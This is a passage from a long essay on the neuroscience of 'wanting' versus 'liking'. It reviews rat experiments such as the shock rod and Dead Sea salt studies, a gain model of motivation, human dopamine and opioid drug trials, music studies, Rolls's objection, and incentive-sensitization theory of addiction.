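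The rats' failure to eat is harder to interpret than their liking reactions. Animals need dopamine in the dorsal striatum to move normally, so a rat that never approaches its food may have trouble starting to walk. Experiments that raise dopamine avoid this problem. Robinson and Berridge report that stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue and eat more food but did not increase their liking reactions to it.

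### A rod that gives shocks

If "wanting" doesn't depend on liking, it should be possible to make an animal "want" something painful. Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) tested this in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*. They used a virus to make neurons in the central amygdala of rats sensitive to light, so that a laser could activate them through an optical fiber. A rod wrapped in electrified wire stuck out of one wall of the cage. The laser came on whenever a rat got within two centimeters of the rod, and a rat that touched the rod got a shock.

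Control rats, whose neurons didn't respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. Most kicked bedding toward it, which is how rats defend themselves against a threat. In 20-minute sessions, the stimulated rats received an average of five shocks on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at the shocks as the controls did, but they came back within seconds or minutes, and about two-thirds chewed the rod.

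When the researchers hid the rod behind a barrier, all five of the stimulated rats they tested climbed over it, about five times each. In another test, rats could poke their noses into a hole to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod. They poked for this sound more than three times as often as for a sound from their home cage.

Warlow and colleagues tested whether the rats put up with the shocks because the laser itself felt good. When rats could turn on the laser by touching a harmless metal spout, only 7 of 29 did so in any quantity. The laser also failed to attract rats to a nearly identical rod that gave no shocks.

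The flinching is evidence that the stimulation didn't dull the pain. So is a test in which a tone signaled a foot shock that the rats couldn't avoid. The same stimulation made them freeze for longer when they heard the tone, whereas a painkiller should have shortened the freezing.

This last result also shows that the stimulation isn't simply a switch for "wanting", since it increased attraction in one setting and fear in another. Warlow and colleagues suggest that the situation helps determine which it produces. The rod stayed in one place and shocked only the rats that touched it, whereas the foot shocks were stronger and inescapable.

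They also point out that attraction to the rod isn't the same as a desire for pain. Some rats seemed to hold a paw back briefly, as if to avoid a shock, before they got too close and received one.

Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the experiment in the same laboratory and found a larger effect, about 14 shocks a session compared with 1.75 for controls. Stimulating only the neurons with D1 dopamine receptors worked as well as stimulating every type of neuron. Stimulating only those with D2 receptors didn't work, though that group had only four rats. When the researchers left the laser off for a day, contact with the rod fell to less than a quarter of its previous level. Most of the attraction returned when they turned the laser back on.

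In this experiment, however, about 60% of the rats would work for the laser alone, so many of them probably found it rewarding. The 11 rats that wouldn't work for it still received about 14 shocks a session. Although this group was small, that is strong evidence that the laser's own appeal doesn't explain the attraction.

Researchers have no measure of liking for electric shocks comparable to lip licking for sugar. The evidence that the rats didn't like the rod is therefore indirect, but fairly convincing. The rats flinched, and in an earlier experiment similar stimulation made rats pursue sugar more without increasing their liking reactions.

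### A gain on learned value

Zhang and colleagues turned the second of the four steps, the gain, into mathematics. Their model keeps the learned value of a cue as it is and calculates a separate quantity, the "wanting" that the cue triggers at this moment:

"wanting" = κr + γV(next)

Here r is the reward the animal learned to associate directly with the cue, V(next) is the learned value of what comes after, and γ is the discount, as before. The new term, κ (kappa), is a positive number that depends on the state of the body. When κ is 1, "wanting" equals learned value. Hunger or a drug such as amphetamine raises κ above 1, and a full stomach lowers it below 1. Each appetite has its own κ, so thirst can make a water cue more attractive without doing the same for a food cue, though Zhang and colleagues allow for some spillover.

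Because κ multiplies only r, a cue immediately before a reward should gain much more than an earlier one. Zhang and colleagues tested this with rats that had learned that two cues in a row led to sugar. Suppose the sugar is worth 10 and γ is 0.9.

| Cue | "Wanting" when κ = 1 | "Wanting" when κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Second | 1 × 10 = 10 | 2 × 10 = 20 |

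The experiment was designed to separate signals of prediction error, "wanting" and pleasure in time. The first cue indicates that sugar is coming, so the prediction error signal should be largest there. The "wanting" signal should be largest at the second cue, and the pleasure signal at the sugar itself. The recordings came from neurons in the ventral pallidum, through which much of the dopamine system's influence on behavior passes. Amphetamine selectively increased the response to the second cue. Earlier doses that had sensitized the rats had the same effect, and the two together had the largest effect.

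Economists use a formula of the same form to describe people who make sensible plans for next week but give in to temptation today. It fits the smoker well, because a high κ has little effect on her in the morning, when the packet is at the shop, but a large effect in the evening, when it is on the table.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

If r is negative and κ is positive, their product is negative, so multiplying r by κ could make a cue for something disgusting more or less repellent but never appealing.

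Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether a real cue has this limit. (This is Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of the dopamine studies.) In their experiment, a metal lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing. The 12 rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

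One night the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic the body's signals of salt deficiency, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day the researchers presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior toward the other two levers didn't change. The rats hadn't tasted the salt since the injection, so they couldn't have learned from experience that it would now taste good. After they recovered from the deficiency, the lever stopped attracting them, again before they had tasted the strong salt solution.

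To allow for reversals like this one, the model has a second form, in which the gain is added instead of multiplied:

"wanting" = r + log κ + γV(next)

In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the learned value of the salt cue approaches −1.3. If nothing of value follows the salt, the two forms give these results:

| κ | Multiplying | Adding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.26 | −2.91 |
| 1 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
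| 2 | −2.60 | −0.61 |
| 5 | −6.50 | +0.31 |

As the need for salt raises κ, the multiplying form makes the lever more repellent, while the adding form makes it less repellent and eventually attractive.

Making κ negative, which might seem a simpler solution, would also reverse an animal's order of preference. Suppose that three foods have values of 3, 2 and 1, and that an illness makes all of them unpleasant. Multiplying by −1 gives −3, −2 and −1, so the former favorite becomes the most unpleasant. Subtracting 4 gives −1, −2 and −3, so the favorite is still the least unpleasant, which Zhang and colleagues think is closer to what usually happens.

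The model provides no independent way to determine which form applies in a given case or how large κ should be, so it describes the reversal better than it explains it.

The salt experiment also doesn't separate "wanting" from liking, only from learned value. More than 80% of the rats showed liking reactions to the lever before any salt arrived, and when they tasted the salt, they showed liking reactions 40 times as often as on any earlier day.

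### Dopamine as a learning signal

Many researchers think dopamine's main function is to drive learning by signaling prediction errors. On this view, "wanting" needs no separate mechanism. McClure, Daw and Montague proposed that the "wanting" a cue triggers is simply the cue's learned value, V, which prediction errors have built up.

The two accounts make different predictions about the salt lever. Suppose training leaves the lever's value at −10, salt is worth +10 to a rat in its new state, and each taste closes a tenth of the gap. On the learning account, the lever should be as repellent as before when it first reappears. Its value should rise to −8 after one taste and become positive only after the seventh. On the incentive salience account, the lever can be attractive as soon as it reappears. The rats were attracted to the lever before they had tasted any salt in their new state, and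 their attraction did not increase once salt began to follow the lever.

This is good evidence against the view that "wanting" is just stored value, but dopamine could still play a part in learning, because a signal that teaches could also be sensitive to the body's needs. Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, measured how much dopamine a food cue triggered in the accumbens of rats. The cue triggered less dopamine after the rats had eaten their fill, even though it had not been followed by food again in the meantime.

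The model in *Reward Bases* reproduces a similar result. It learns a separate value for each type of reward and weights each one by the animal's current need for it, so the prediction error that a cue triggers changes as soon as the need does. If this is right, the two accounts are compatible, since one dopamine signal could carry a prediction error already adjusted for the state of the body. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning in the basal ganglia* likewise makes the appeal of salt depend on how much the body has, and treats the salt results as a good fit with incentive salience.

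Dayan, who has done much to develop the learning account, and Berridge distinguish two kinds of learner in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014). A model-free learner stores only how good or bad things have been after a cue, while a model-based learner also stores what the cue predicts. Only the salt lever became attractive to the salt rats, so they must have connected it with saltiness in particular, which makes them model-based learners.

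Ordinary planning would still not have been enough, because a rat that looked ahead would have remembered only disgusting experiences of intense salt. Dayan and Berridge therefore think the brain evaluates the expected taste afresh, using the body's current state. One simple way to do this goes back to Pavlov, who thought a cue partly activates the brain's response to what it predicts. If the lever produces a faint version of the response to salt, a rat that is short of salt may react to the lever much as it would to salt.

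*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a later finding that complicates the idea that dopamine in the accumbens drives this process. Blocking dopamine receptors there had no effect on salt appetite, although it did affect how much water the animals drank, so the drug was evidently working. The experiment tested appetite for salt, not attraction to a learned cue, and the same researchers found that dopamine neurons respond differently to the taste of salt when the body needs it. Even so, the result suggests that dopamine in the accumbens may matter more for some rewards than for others.

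### Byrnes's alternative

In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes attributes the rats' change of behavior to innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem rather than to a gain on the cue's value. He thinks the learned parts of the brain made the same forecast before and after the injection, roughly that intense salt was about to arrive, but the innate circuits responded to it differently. These circuits respond negatively to the forecast when the body has enough salt, but with positive valence (in Byrnes's motivational sense) when it is short of salt. Positive valence makes the rat go ahead with whatever it is thinking of doing.

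Byrnes wanted to explain why animals often fail to adjust in this way. In experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they favored the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. The others pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, as if they didn't know that sugar water is better for thirst.

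His main explanation is that forecasts of bodily events, such as a taste in the mouth, fade if the event is more than a few seconds or steps away. In the salt experiment, the squirt came as soon as the lever withdrew. In the other experiment, a rat had to press the lever, walk to the dispenser and open a flap before it could drink.

The flap provides some good evidence for this. Rats that had learned the task while hungry kept pressing the lever when full, but seldom opened the flap. Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon, and he felt no nausea until he saw it.

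Dickinson and a colleague found an apparent counterexample. Rats short of salt immediately pressed a lever more if they had drunk salt water in the same cage, even though they had to walk from the lever to the drink. But it made no difference whether pressing the lever had given them salt water or plain water. Byrnes infers that the cage itself made the rats expect salt and so made them more eager to act in general, with the lever as the obvious thing to act on.

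Byrnes is not sure that his account of the original salt experiment is correct. The rats may have been slightly short of salt at times while growing up, and their feed probably tasted a little salty. If so, they could have learned from these mild experiences that salt is good when they need it, and applied this to a much stronger taste. Byrnes thinks this is less likely but worth checking. If it is true, the experiment would lose most of its value as evidence against the learning account.

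In both Byrnes's explanation and the model with κ, what the rat has learned about the lever stays the same, and the body's need changes what that knowledge leads to. They differ mainly in where this change happens. Berridge and his colleagues emphasize the dopamine system and the regions it supplies, while Byrnes emphasizes innate circuits below them. The finding that salt appetite survives without dopamine signaling in the accumbens fits Byrnes's explanation slightly better.

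### Carruthers on goals without evaluation

Carruthers asks what sort of mental state "wanting" is in *Liking versus Wanting*, a draft he decided not to revise after a reviewer pointed out its overlap with work by Richard Holton and Berridge. As an everyday example, he describes playing a few games of solitaire as a break from writing. He decides that the next game will be the last, then finds himself starting another. By then he is bored, expects no enjoyment from winning, and has nothing against going back to work.

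He doesn't think this can be mere habit. A habit is fairly easy to interrupt, and blocking it doesn't usually cause distress, whereas a person who craves a drug may become very upset if she can't get it. She will also take it in an unfamiliar way if the usual one isn't available, so she is pursuing the drug rather than following a routine. Her craving also isn't much like an emotional impulse, such as the urge to run from a bear, because she may make elaborate plans to satisfy it.

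Carruthers concludes that "wanting" is a goal, and that people can acquire a goal in two ways. They can imagine their options, feel how good or bad each seems, and choose one, or a cue can create the goal without any evaluation. The second way explains how someone can plan intelligently to get something she sees nothing good in. It also supports Heathwood's decision to leave "wanting" out of welfare, since a goal formed without evaluation is no evidence that the person finds its object appealing.

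This proposal fits the rats that climbed a barrier to reach the shock rod, but not the salt rats. Carruthers holds that a cue creates a goal because its outcome has been rewarding in the past. His main evidence is that rats will keep working for a food that now makes them sick, and stop only once they taste it again. But the salt rats approached the salt lever even though the salt had never been rewarding. His account seems to need something like κ, which would let the state of the body affect which goals a cue creates. It also doesn't easily explain the nibbling, because chewing on a metal lever isn't a sensible way to get salt.

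### "Wanting" as a natural kind

The evidence from rats that "wanting" is a separate process is stronger than the evidence that liking is, because experiments have separated "wanting" from both learned value and pleasure.

The evidence for a common mechanism is good but incomplete. Warlow and colleagues also gave rats a choice between sugar and cocaine, and paired the laser with one of them. By the fourth day the rats chose the paired reward 87% of the time, whichever it was, while control rats chose the two about equally. Afterward, the rats that had pursued sugar, cocaine or the shock rod all had raised activity in many of the same brain areas, including the midbrain area that supplies dopamine to the accumbens. Another was the part of the accumbens that contains the hedonic hotspot, so "wanting" and liking seem to be separate processes that share some tissue.

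Fear is the greater difficulty for the view that "wanting" is a natural kind. If the same neurons can make a rat approach one thing and freeze at another, the natural kind may be motivational salience, a broader category that includes both "wanting" and dread. Berridge and his colleagues take this possibility seriously. "Wanting" would still be separate from liking, but it would be only part of a natural kind.

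Findings about "wanting" carry over to new cases. Before Robinson and Berridge's experiment with levers, their laboratory had trained rats to associate one tone with salt and another with sugar, and had recorded from their ventral pallidum. Once the rats were short of salt, the salt tone produced as much firing as the sugar tone, although they hadn't yet tasted salt in that state. Robinson and Berridge then found the matching change in behavior using levers as cues instead of tones.

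The results cover sugar, salt, cocaine and even a source of pain, but nearly all of them come from rats. Many of the most striking ones, including both shock-rod experiments, come from Berridge's laboratory at the University of Michigan, so a replication from another laboratory would be useful.

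## Whether the separation holds in people

Berridge wrote in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that 30 years of results from animals and 15 years of results from people confirm that "wanting" and liking are distinct. Some of the human results are good, but others conflict with them, partly because researchers have measured "wanting" in very different ways. Unlike rats, people can tell a researcher what they want and what they enjoy. Below, "reported wanting" means how much people say they want something when asked, which may or may not reflect "wanting" in Berridge's sense.

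### Lower dopamine and unchanged pleasure

Two common ways to reduce a volunteer's dopamine signals for a few hours are a drug that blocks dopamine receptors and a diet that lacks tyrosine and phenylalanine, the amino acids from which the body makes dopamine. The University of Bristol's *Food reward* describes using this diet to study appetite.

Robinson and Berridge cite several studies in which lower dopamine reduced how much people said they wanted a reward but not how much they said they liked it. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, summarizes this research in the same way and adds that the rewards included food, cocaine and heroin. Rolls is a neuroscientist who thinks wanting and liking seldom separate in ordinary life, so his agreement counts for something.

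Parkinson's disease provides a longer-lasting test, since it kills neurons that supply dopamine. Some patients become apathetic and stop pursuing things they used to enjoy, but Robinson and Berridge report that such patients gave normal pleasure ratings to sugar and to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes. They resemble the dopamine-depleted rats, which wouldn't eat but still licked their lips at sugar. The resemblance isn't exact, because the disease usually removes much more dopamine from the dorsal striatum than from the accumbens, whereas the rats lost nearly all of it in both.

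### Patients who stimulated their own brains

In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath described a young man, known as B-19, who could press a button to send current through electrodes deep in his brain. He pressed it more than a thousand times in a session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose surgeons had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to relieve chronic pain. The current also gave her erotic sensations that stopped short of orgasm. She came to spend whole days stimulating herself, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged others to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

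Berridge and his colleagues think that electrodes like these produced "wanting" with little or no pleasure. The woman's case fits this well, because she had frequent attacks of anxiety and tried to stop. B-19's case is much less clear. Heath thought the stimulation made B-19 euphoric, and B-19's urge to continue doesn't show that Heath was wrong. B-19 also had a history of drug use. Heath was trying to change his sexual orientation, which makes the experiment indefensible and B-19's reports to him hard to trust.

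In both cases, the doctors could measure pleasure only by what the patient said and did. The cases make it plausible that a person can feel driven to repeat something she barely enjoys, but they provide no evidence about which brain chemicals are responsible.

### Two trials of the same drugs

Two research groups, one in Vienna and one in Zurich, gave healthy volunteers either 400 milligrams of amisulpride, which blocks one family of dopamine receptors, 50 milligrams of naltrexone, which blocks opioid receptors, or a placebo. If people resemble rats, amisulpride should reduce only "wanting". Naltrexone should reduce both "wanting" and liking, because opioid drugs in the accumbens hotspot increased both in rats.

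Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020), in *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, tested 131 people in Vienna with two kinds of reward, chocolate-flavored milk and gentle strokes on the forearm. The volunteers saw which reward was on offer, rated how much they wanted it, and squeezed a handle, with harder squeezes giving them a better chance of getting it. They then received either that reward or a less appealing one, and rated how much they liked it. Electrodes recorded the facial muscles that produce frowns and smiles, making the study one of the closest human counterparts to the experiments on rats' facial reactions.

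In *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity* (2021), Soutschek, Weber and colleagues analyzed ratings from 116 people. The participants lay in a brain scanner, looked at pictures of 40 everyday objects, such as candles and batteries, and rated how much they wanted each object and how much they liked it. Between two rounds of ratings, they played a game for the objects and took home the ones they won.

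| Measure | Placebo | Amisulpride | Naltrexone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort for milk, % of strongest squeeze (Korb and colleagues) | 80.2 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| Effort for touch, % of strongest squeeze (Korb and colleagues) | 76.1 | 78.3 | 73.8 |
| Change in smiling as liking increases (Korb and colleagues) | +5.7 | +0.6 | −7.9 |
| Reported wanting for objects, 0 to 10 (Soutschek and colleagues) | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
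| Reported liking for objects, 0 to 10 (Soutschek and colleagues) | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

In Vienna, both drugs reduced the effort people made for milk but not for touch. Neither drug changed reported wanting or liking. Korb and colleagues checked this by comparing a statistical model that took account of the drugs with one that ignored them. The model that ignored the drugs was overwhelmingly better at predicting the liking ratings, but its advantage for wanting was only about two to one. The evidence that the drugs had no effect is therefore much weaker for reported wanting than for reported liking.

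In Zurich, naltrexone reduced reported wanting by 0.4 points, a modest effect, and left reported liking unchanged. Amisulpride had no reliable effect on either.

The dopamine blocker therefore reduced effort, as expected from the rat experiments, but not reported wanting. The second result is weak evidence, because amisulpride can increase dopamine signals at doses up to about 300 milligrams, and 400 milligrams is near the bottom of the range in which it reduces them. The Zurich volunteers also started rating only an hour after taking the pill, and later that day the drug did affect their performance on other tasks, including one that measured their reactions to cues.

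People on placebo tended to smile more at rewards they liked more, while people on naltrexone tended to smile less at them. Korb and colleagues conclude that opioids affect the pleasure of receiving a reward and that dopamine doesn't. But after they corrected for the number of tests, the difference among the three groups had a p-value of 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A second analysis with a different statistical method did support the difference between naltrexone and placebo. The amisulpride group fell between the other two and didn't differ reliably from either. The trial therefore provides some evidence that blocking opioids reduces smiles of pleasure, but very little evidence that blocking dopamine has no effect on them.

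Naltrexone's effect on wanting is less surprising given that an opioid drug also made rats eat more when it acted on brain sites where it didn't increase liking. But neither result fits a simple division in which dopamine produces "wanting" and opioids produce liking.

### The pleasure of music

*Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (Ferreri, Mas-Herrero and colleagues, 2019) reports the result that fits the rat experiments least well. Twenty-seven healthy people each took part in three sessions, with a different pill before each one: levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine; risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors; and a placebo. The measures included ratings of pleasure and how much money people would pay for a song, according to the University of Barcelona, where some of the researchers work. Levodopa increased both the pleasure of the music and the motivation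 to hear more of it, and risperidone reduced both.

This design is stronger than that of the two trials in one respect, because it compares each person with herself. Drowsiness doesn't easily explain the results, because although risperidone might dull any experience by making people sleepy, that wouldn't explain why levodopa made the music more enjoyable.

Berridge's supporters could reply that much of the pleasure of music comes from anticipating what happens next, such as the return of a chorus. A drug that strengthens anticipation might therefore make music more enjoyable indirectly, without making sugar taste more pleasant. This reply seems plausible, but in making it they would concede that dopamine contributes to some human pleasures.

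Opioids also seem to contribute to the pleasure of music. Mallik, Chanda and Levitin (2017), in *Anhedonia to music and mu-opioids*, found that naltrexone weakened people's emotional responses to music. But it weakened negative emotions as well as positive ones, so it may dull emotion in general.

*Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, a 2025 scanning study, used a radioactive tracer that binds to opioid receptors. Binding in the accumbens during music was related to how many pleasurable chills people felt. Music also increased binding in several regions, which is hard to interpret because opioids released by the brain usually compete with the tracer and reduce its binding.

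A similar study of dopamine found no connection with pleasure. In *Music engages the phasic dopaminergic D1-receptor system in humans* (2026), Fritz, Girbardt and colleagues had 15 people listen to an hour of instrumental music. On another day they heard a version that combined each piece with copies of itself at two other pitches, which made it dissonant throughout. On average they rated the original 84 out of 100 for pleasantness and the dissonant version 31. A tracer for D1 dopamine receptors bound slightly less during music than during silence (1.27 against 1.31), which suggests that music released dopamine. But the average binding was 1.22 for both versions.

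The comparison with silence is shaky, because the silent scans were done at about nine in the morning and the musical ones at about three in the afternoon. The comparison between the two versions doesn't have this problem, but it could still have missed a modest difference because the study had only 15 people. A scan lasting an hour and a half also can't pick out a burst of dopamine at a favorite passage. Even the comparison between versions is weaker evidence than the drug experiment, in which the researchers changed dopamine and observed the effect on pleasure.

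### Anticipation and receipt in the scanner

If "wanting" and liking are separate, different parts of the brain might be active before a reward and when it arrives. Sambuco and Versace (2026), in *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, scanned 23 people, most of them with obesity, while they looked at pictures. Some were photographs of food in a red or yellow frame. One color meant the person could press a button for a small squirt of orange juice, and the other meant no juice was available. The accumbens responded strongly to the food photographs when juice was available. It didn't respond to photographs from the same set when no juice was available, or even to erotic pictures.

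Nineteen of the participants accepted the juice on some trials and declined it on others. While they looked at the photograph, the accumbens was more active if they went on to accept. When the juice arrived, accumbens activity no longer differed between the two kinds of trial, but activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, did. Sambuco and Versace think this pattern is consistent with "wanting" before the reward and liking after it.

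It is, but the study is weak evidence for the distinction. The researchers acknowledge that they never asked participants how much they enjoyed the juice, so their data don't connect the later activity with pleasure. They also compared receiving juice with receiving nothing, which differ in taste and swallowing as well as in pleasure. The prefrontal region's activity also differed between the two kinds of trial while participants viewed the photograph, so it isn't specific to receiving a reward.

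Prediction error could also explain the accumbens signal. Once someone had pressed the button for yes, they expected the juice, just as the smoker expected the cigarette. The formula for δ therefore predicts a large signal at the photograph and none at the juice, whether or not "wanting" is a separate process.

### Asking people what they want

*Guidelines for assessment of affect-related constructs* describes two common ways to measure "wanting" in people. Researchers can see how much work someone will do for a reward, or ask how much they want it. Asking is easier, but it may measure something other than wanting.

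If you show someone a chocolate bar and ask how much she wants it, she will probably imagine eating it and tell you how good that would be. Her answer is then a forecast of pleasure (predicted utility), which is easy to confuse with "wanting".

*Measuring wanting and liking from animals to humans* (Pool, Sennwald and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the methods of human studies and concluded that this confusion is common. Most studies defined the two terms as animal research does, but many measured wanting in much the same way as others measured liking. Pool and colleagues think that expected pleasantness, which is neither "wanting" nor liking, may explain many of the contradictory results. They recommend measuring "wanting" by a person's reactions to a cue for something their body currently needs. The Zurich trial was a poor test by that standard, because its volunteers had fasted for six hours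 but rated candles and batteries.

Ratings of liking have the opposite problem. The Zurich volunteers rated how much they liked objects they weren't using or even holding, so those ratings may not reflect the pleasure of having a reward. Someone who has just eaten a large dinner may say a slice of cake wouldn't be pleasant and mean only that she is too full to want it, even if a crumb would taste as good as ever.

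Each kind of rating can therefore contaminate the other, and the two are often very similar. In the Zurich trial, wanting and liking ratings had a correlation of 0.71, so they shared about half of their variation. In *Touch Satiety*, people rated repeated strokes on the skin, and the correlation between their average ratings of pleasantness and of wanting was 0.91, so the two shared about 83% of their variation. The correlation can't show whether people really want touch to the extent that they enjoy it or whether they treated the two questions as the same.

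A difference between the ratings is also hard to interpret. Havermans (2011), in *You say it's liking, I say it's wanting*, points out that researchers can validate measures of wanting and liking only by showing that the two diverge. This can easily become circular, because a researcher might use the same diverging questionnaire scores to conclude both that the questionnaire measures wanting and liking and that the two are separate. To avoid this, she has to predict when the scores should diverge and in which direction. The drug trials made such predictions, several of which failed.

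Measures that don't rely on ratings can be ambiguous too. Robinson and Berridge describe experiments in which happy or angry faces, flashed too briefly to notice, changed how much people wanted a drink. They present this as unconscious "wanting". But Berridge and Kringelbach used results of this kind as evidence of unconscious "liking", and the change in behavior doesn't show which one the faces affected. Effort is probably the best available measure of "wanting", but people will also squeeze a handle harder for something they expect to enjoy.

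If ratings measure "wanting" poorly, the fact that amisulpride didn't change them in Vienna and Zurich shows little, and the reduced effort for milk is more informative. But many of the studies in which lower dopamine reduced wanting but not liking also relied on what people said, so their support for the distinction would be weaker too.

### Rolls's objection

Rolls thinks that "normally, we want because we like." On his theory, genes specify which things are rewarding, and one specification for both wanting and liking can be simpler to evolve than two. A gene that makes sweetness rewarding motivates an animal to work for sweet food and also makes the food pleasant when the animal gets it.

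His best evidence comes from people who eat one food until they are full. Their ratings of its pleasantness fall to about zero, activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex falls, and they stop eating it. If someone then unexpectedly offers them a different food, they find it pleasant and eat more. But these ratings may have the same problem as the slice of cake example. If people who call a food unpleasant partly mean that they don't want any more, it is not surprising that they stop eating it.

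Rolls's theory allows motivation and pleasure to differ. Suppose someone has a 50% chance of getting a fruit juice worth 1 to her. Her motivation beforehand corresponds to an expected value of 0.5, and her pleasure afterwards corresponds to 1 if she gets the juice and 0 if she doesn't. Both still depend on how rewarding the juice is. The different brain activity that Sambuco and Versace found before and after the juice is therefore compatible with both Rolls's theory and Berridge's.

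He also criticizes the evidence from animals. The facial expressions that Berridge counts as liking reactions may be brainstem reflexes, and a rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer enjoys may be acting out of habit. The concern about reflexes is fair, though those reactions also depend on the forebrain. The habit explanation doesn't apply to the salt-deprived rats, which approached a lever they had always avoided.

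Rolls accepts that stimulating the dopamine system can increase wanting without increasing liking, and that interfering with it can do the reverse. But his most important point is that these separations often involve artificial interference with dopamine, or a disorder such as addiction. The examples above mostly support this, since they involve receptor blockers, Parkinson's disease and electrodes.

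However, even a rare separation can reveal two mechanisms. In most cars, one switch turns on both the headlights and the taillights, so a driver may go years without seeing one pair lit and the other dark. If a fuse blows and only the headlights go out, she learns that the two have separate circuits. Lowering a person's dopamine could reveal separate mechanisms in the same way.

This reply answers Rolls only on whether there are two mechanisms. How well people's pursuits indicate what they enjoy depends heavily on how often pursuit and enjoyment diverge, and none of these experiments measured that in ordinary life. Rolls may be right that pursuit is usually a good guide to pleasure in people whose dopamine systems work normally.

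### Two processes and two chemicals

"Wanting" and liking are probably two processes in people as well as in rats. The best human evidence is that lower dopamine can weaken people's motivation without reducing their enjoyment of tastes. Every study behind this has some flaw, but the flaws differ. For example, the Parkinson's patients' ratings of milkshakes aren't affected by problems with asking people what they want, and problems specific to Parkinson's disease don't affect healthy volunteers. Rats and people also have similar dopamine pathways, so it would be surprising if the separation existed only in rats.

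The claim that each process has its own neurochemical is much less plausible. Naltrexone reduced effort in one trial and self-reported wanting in the other, so opioids affect motivation as well as pleasure. Levodopa and risperidone changed the pleasure of music, so dopamine probably affects some pleasures, even if the pleasure of a sweet taste doesn't depend on it.

The rat experiments suggest, more precisely, that a chemical's effect depends on where in the brain it acts. The same opioid drug increased liking in the hotspot and reduced it in the coldspot. Trials with pills can't test this in people, because a pill acts on receptors throughout the brain. Even a perfect measurement of the total dopamine and opioids in the smoker's brain wouldn't reveal how much she enjoys her cigarette.

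## What addiction shows about desire and welfare

Addiction is by far the most common exception that Rolls allows to his rule that people want what they like. For much of the twentieth century, though, the usual explanation of addiction fit this rule. It held that people first took a drug because it felt good, then, once their bodies had adapted, kept taking it to avoid the misery of withdrawal.

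Robinson and Berridge point out that pleasure and withdrawal leave much of addiction unexplained. Nicotine isn't strongly pleasant and cocaine causes only weak withdrawal, yet people become addicted to both. Many people also relapse months or years after their withdrawal has ended.

### Incentive-sensitization theory

In 1993 Robinson and Berridge proposed an alternative, which rests on three claims:

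1. In vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use sensitize the dopamine system, so that it reacts more strongly to the drug and its cues. (This is the opposite of tolerance, in which a drug's effect shrinks with use.)
2. The change lasts for months or years after the person stops.
3. Dopamine produces "wanting", not liking.

If all three are true, cues for the drug will trigger more and more "wanting" as an addiction develops, whether the pleasure rises, falls or stays the same. In the model with κ, sensitization would raise the gain for years, whereas hunger raises it for a few hours.

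A sensitized system overreacts to cues rather than being overactive all the time, and it does so mostly in settings where the person has learned to expect the drug. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight until the plane nears its destination. If craving came only from nicotine withdrawal, it should build steadily from takeoff.

The theory also isn't meant to explain all drug use. Only 25 to 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and under 4% of patients who receive opioids for pain go on to use them problematically. Robinson and Berridge think many people who abuse drugs in their twenties and stop by their forties never became strongly sensitized.

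The theory requires only that "wanting" grow out of proportion to liking, which can happen whether or not liking falls. A smoker who loves every cigarette could be as sensitized as one who barely enjoys them. People often assume that the theory requires addicts to enjoy their drug less and less, and Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in moderate decline. They drew it that way to accommodate colleagues who thought tolerance dulls a drug's pleasure, though they wrote in the same paper that there was little objective evidence for this. People do raise their doses, but perhaps because they have become tolerant to the drug's unpleasant effects.

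Robinson and Berridge conclude that thirty years of evidence has strengthened the theory. Because the theory is their own, tests by other people deserve more weight.

### Evidence from people with addictions

The longest such test followed 190 drinkers in Chicago for ten years. King, Vena and colleagues (2021), in *Subjective Responses to Alcohol*, recruited people aged 21 to 35, some light drinkers and some who binged every week. Each person drank a large dose of alcohol on one laboratory visit and a placebo on another, without knowing which was which. They then rated, on a 100-point scale, how much they liked the effect and how much they would like more of the drink. The researchers repeated the procedure after five and ten years.

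By then, 39 of the 184 people still taking part had alcohol use disorder, the clinical diagnosis for problem drinking. At the first session, these 39 had liked the alcohol more than the others did. Over the decade, their reported wanting rose (p = 0.001). Their liking stayed high, and its further rise wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.104).

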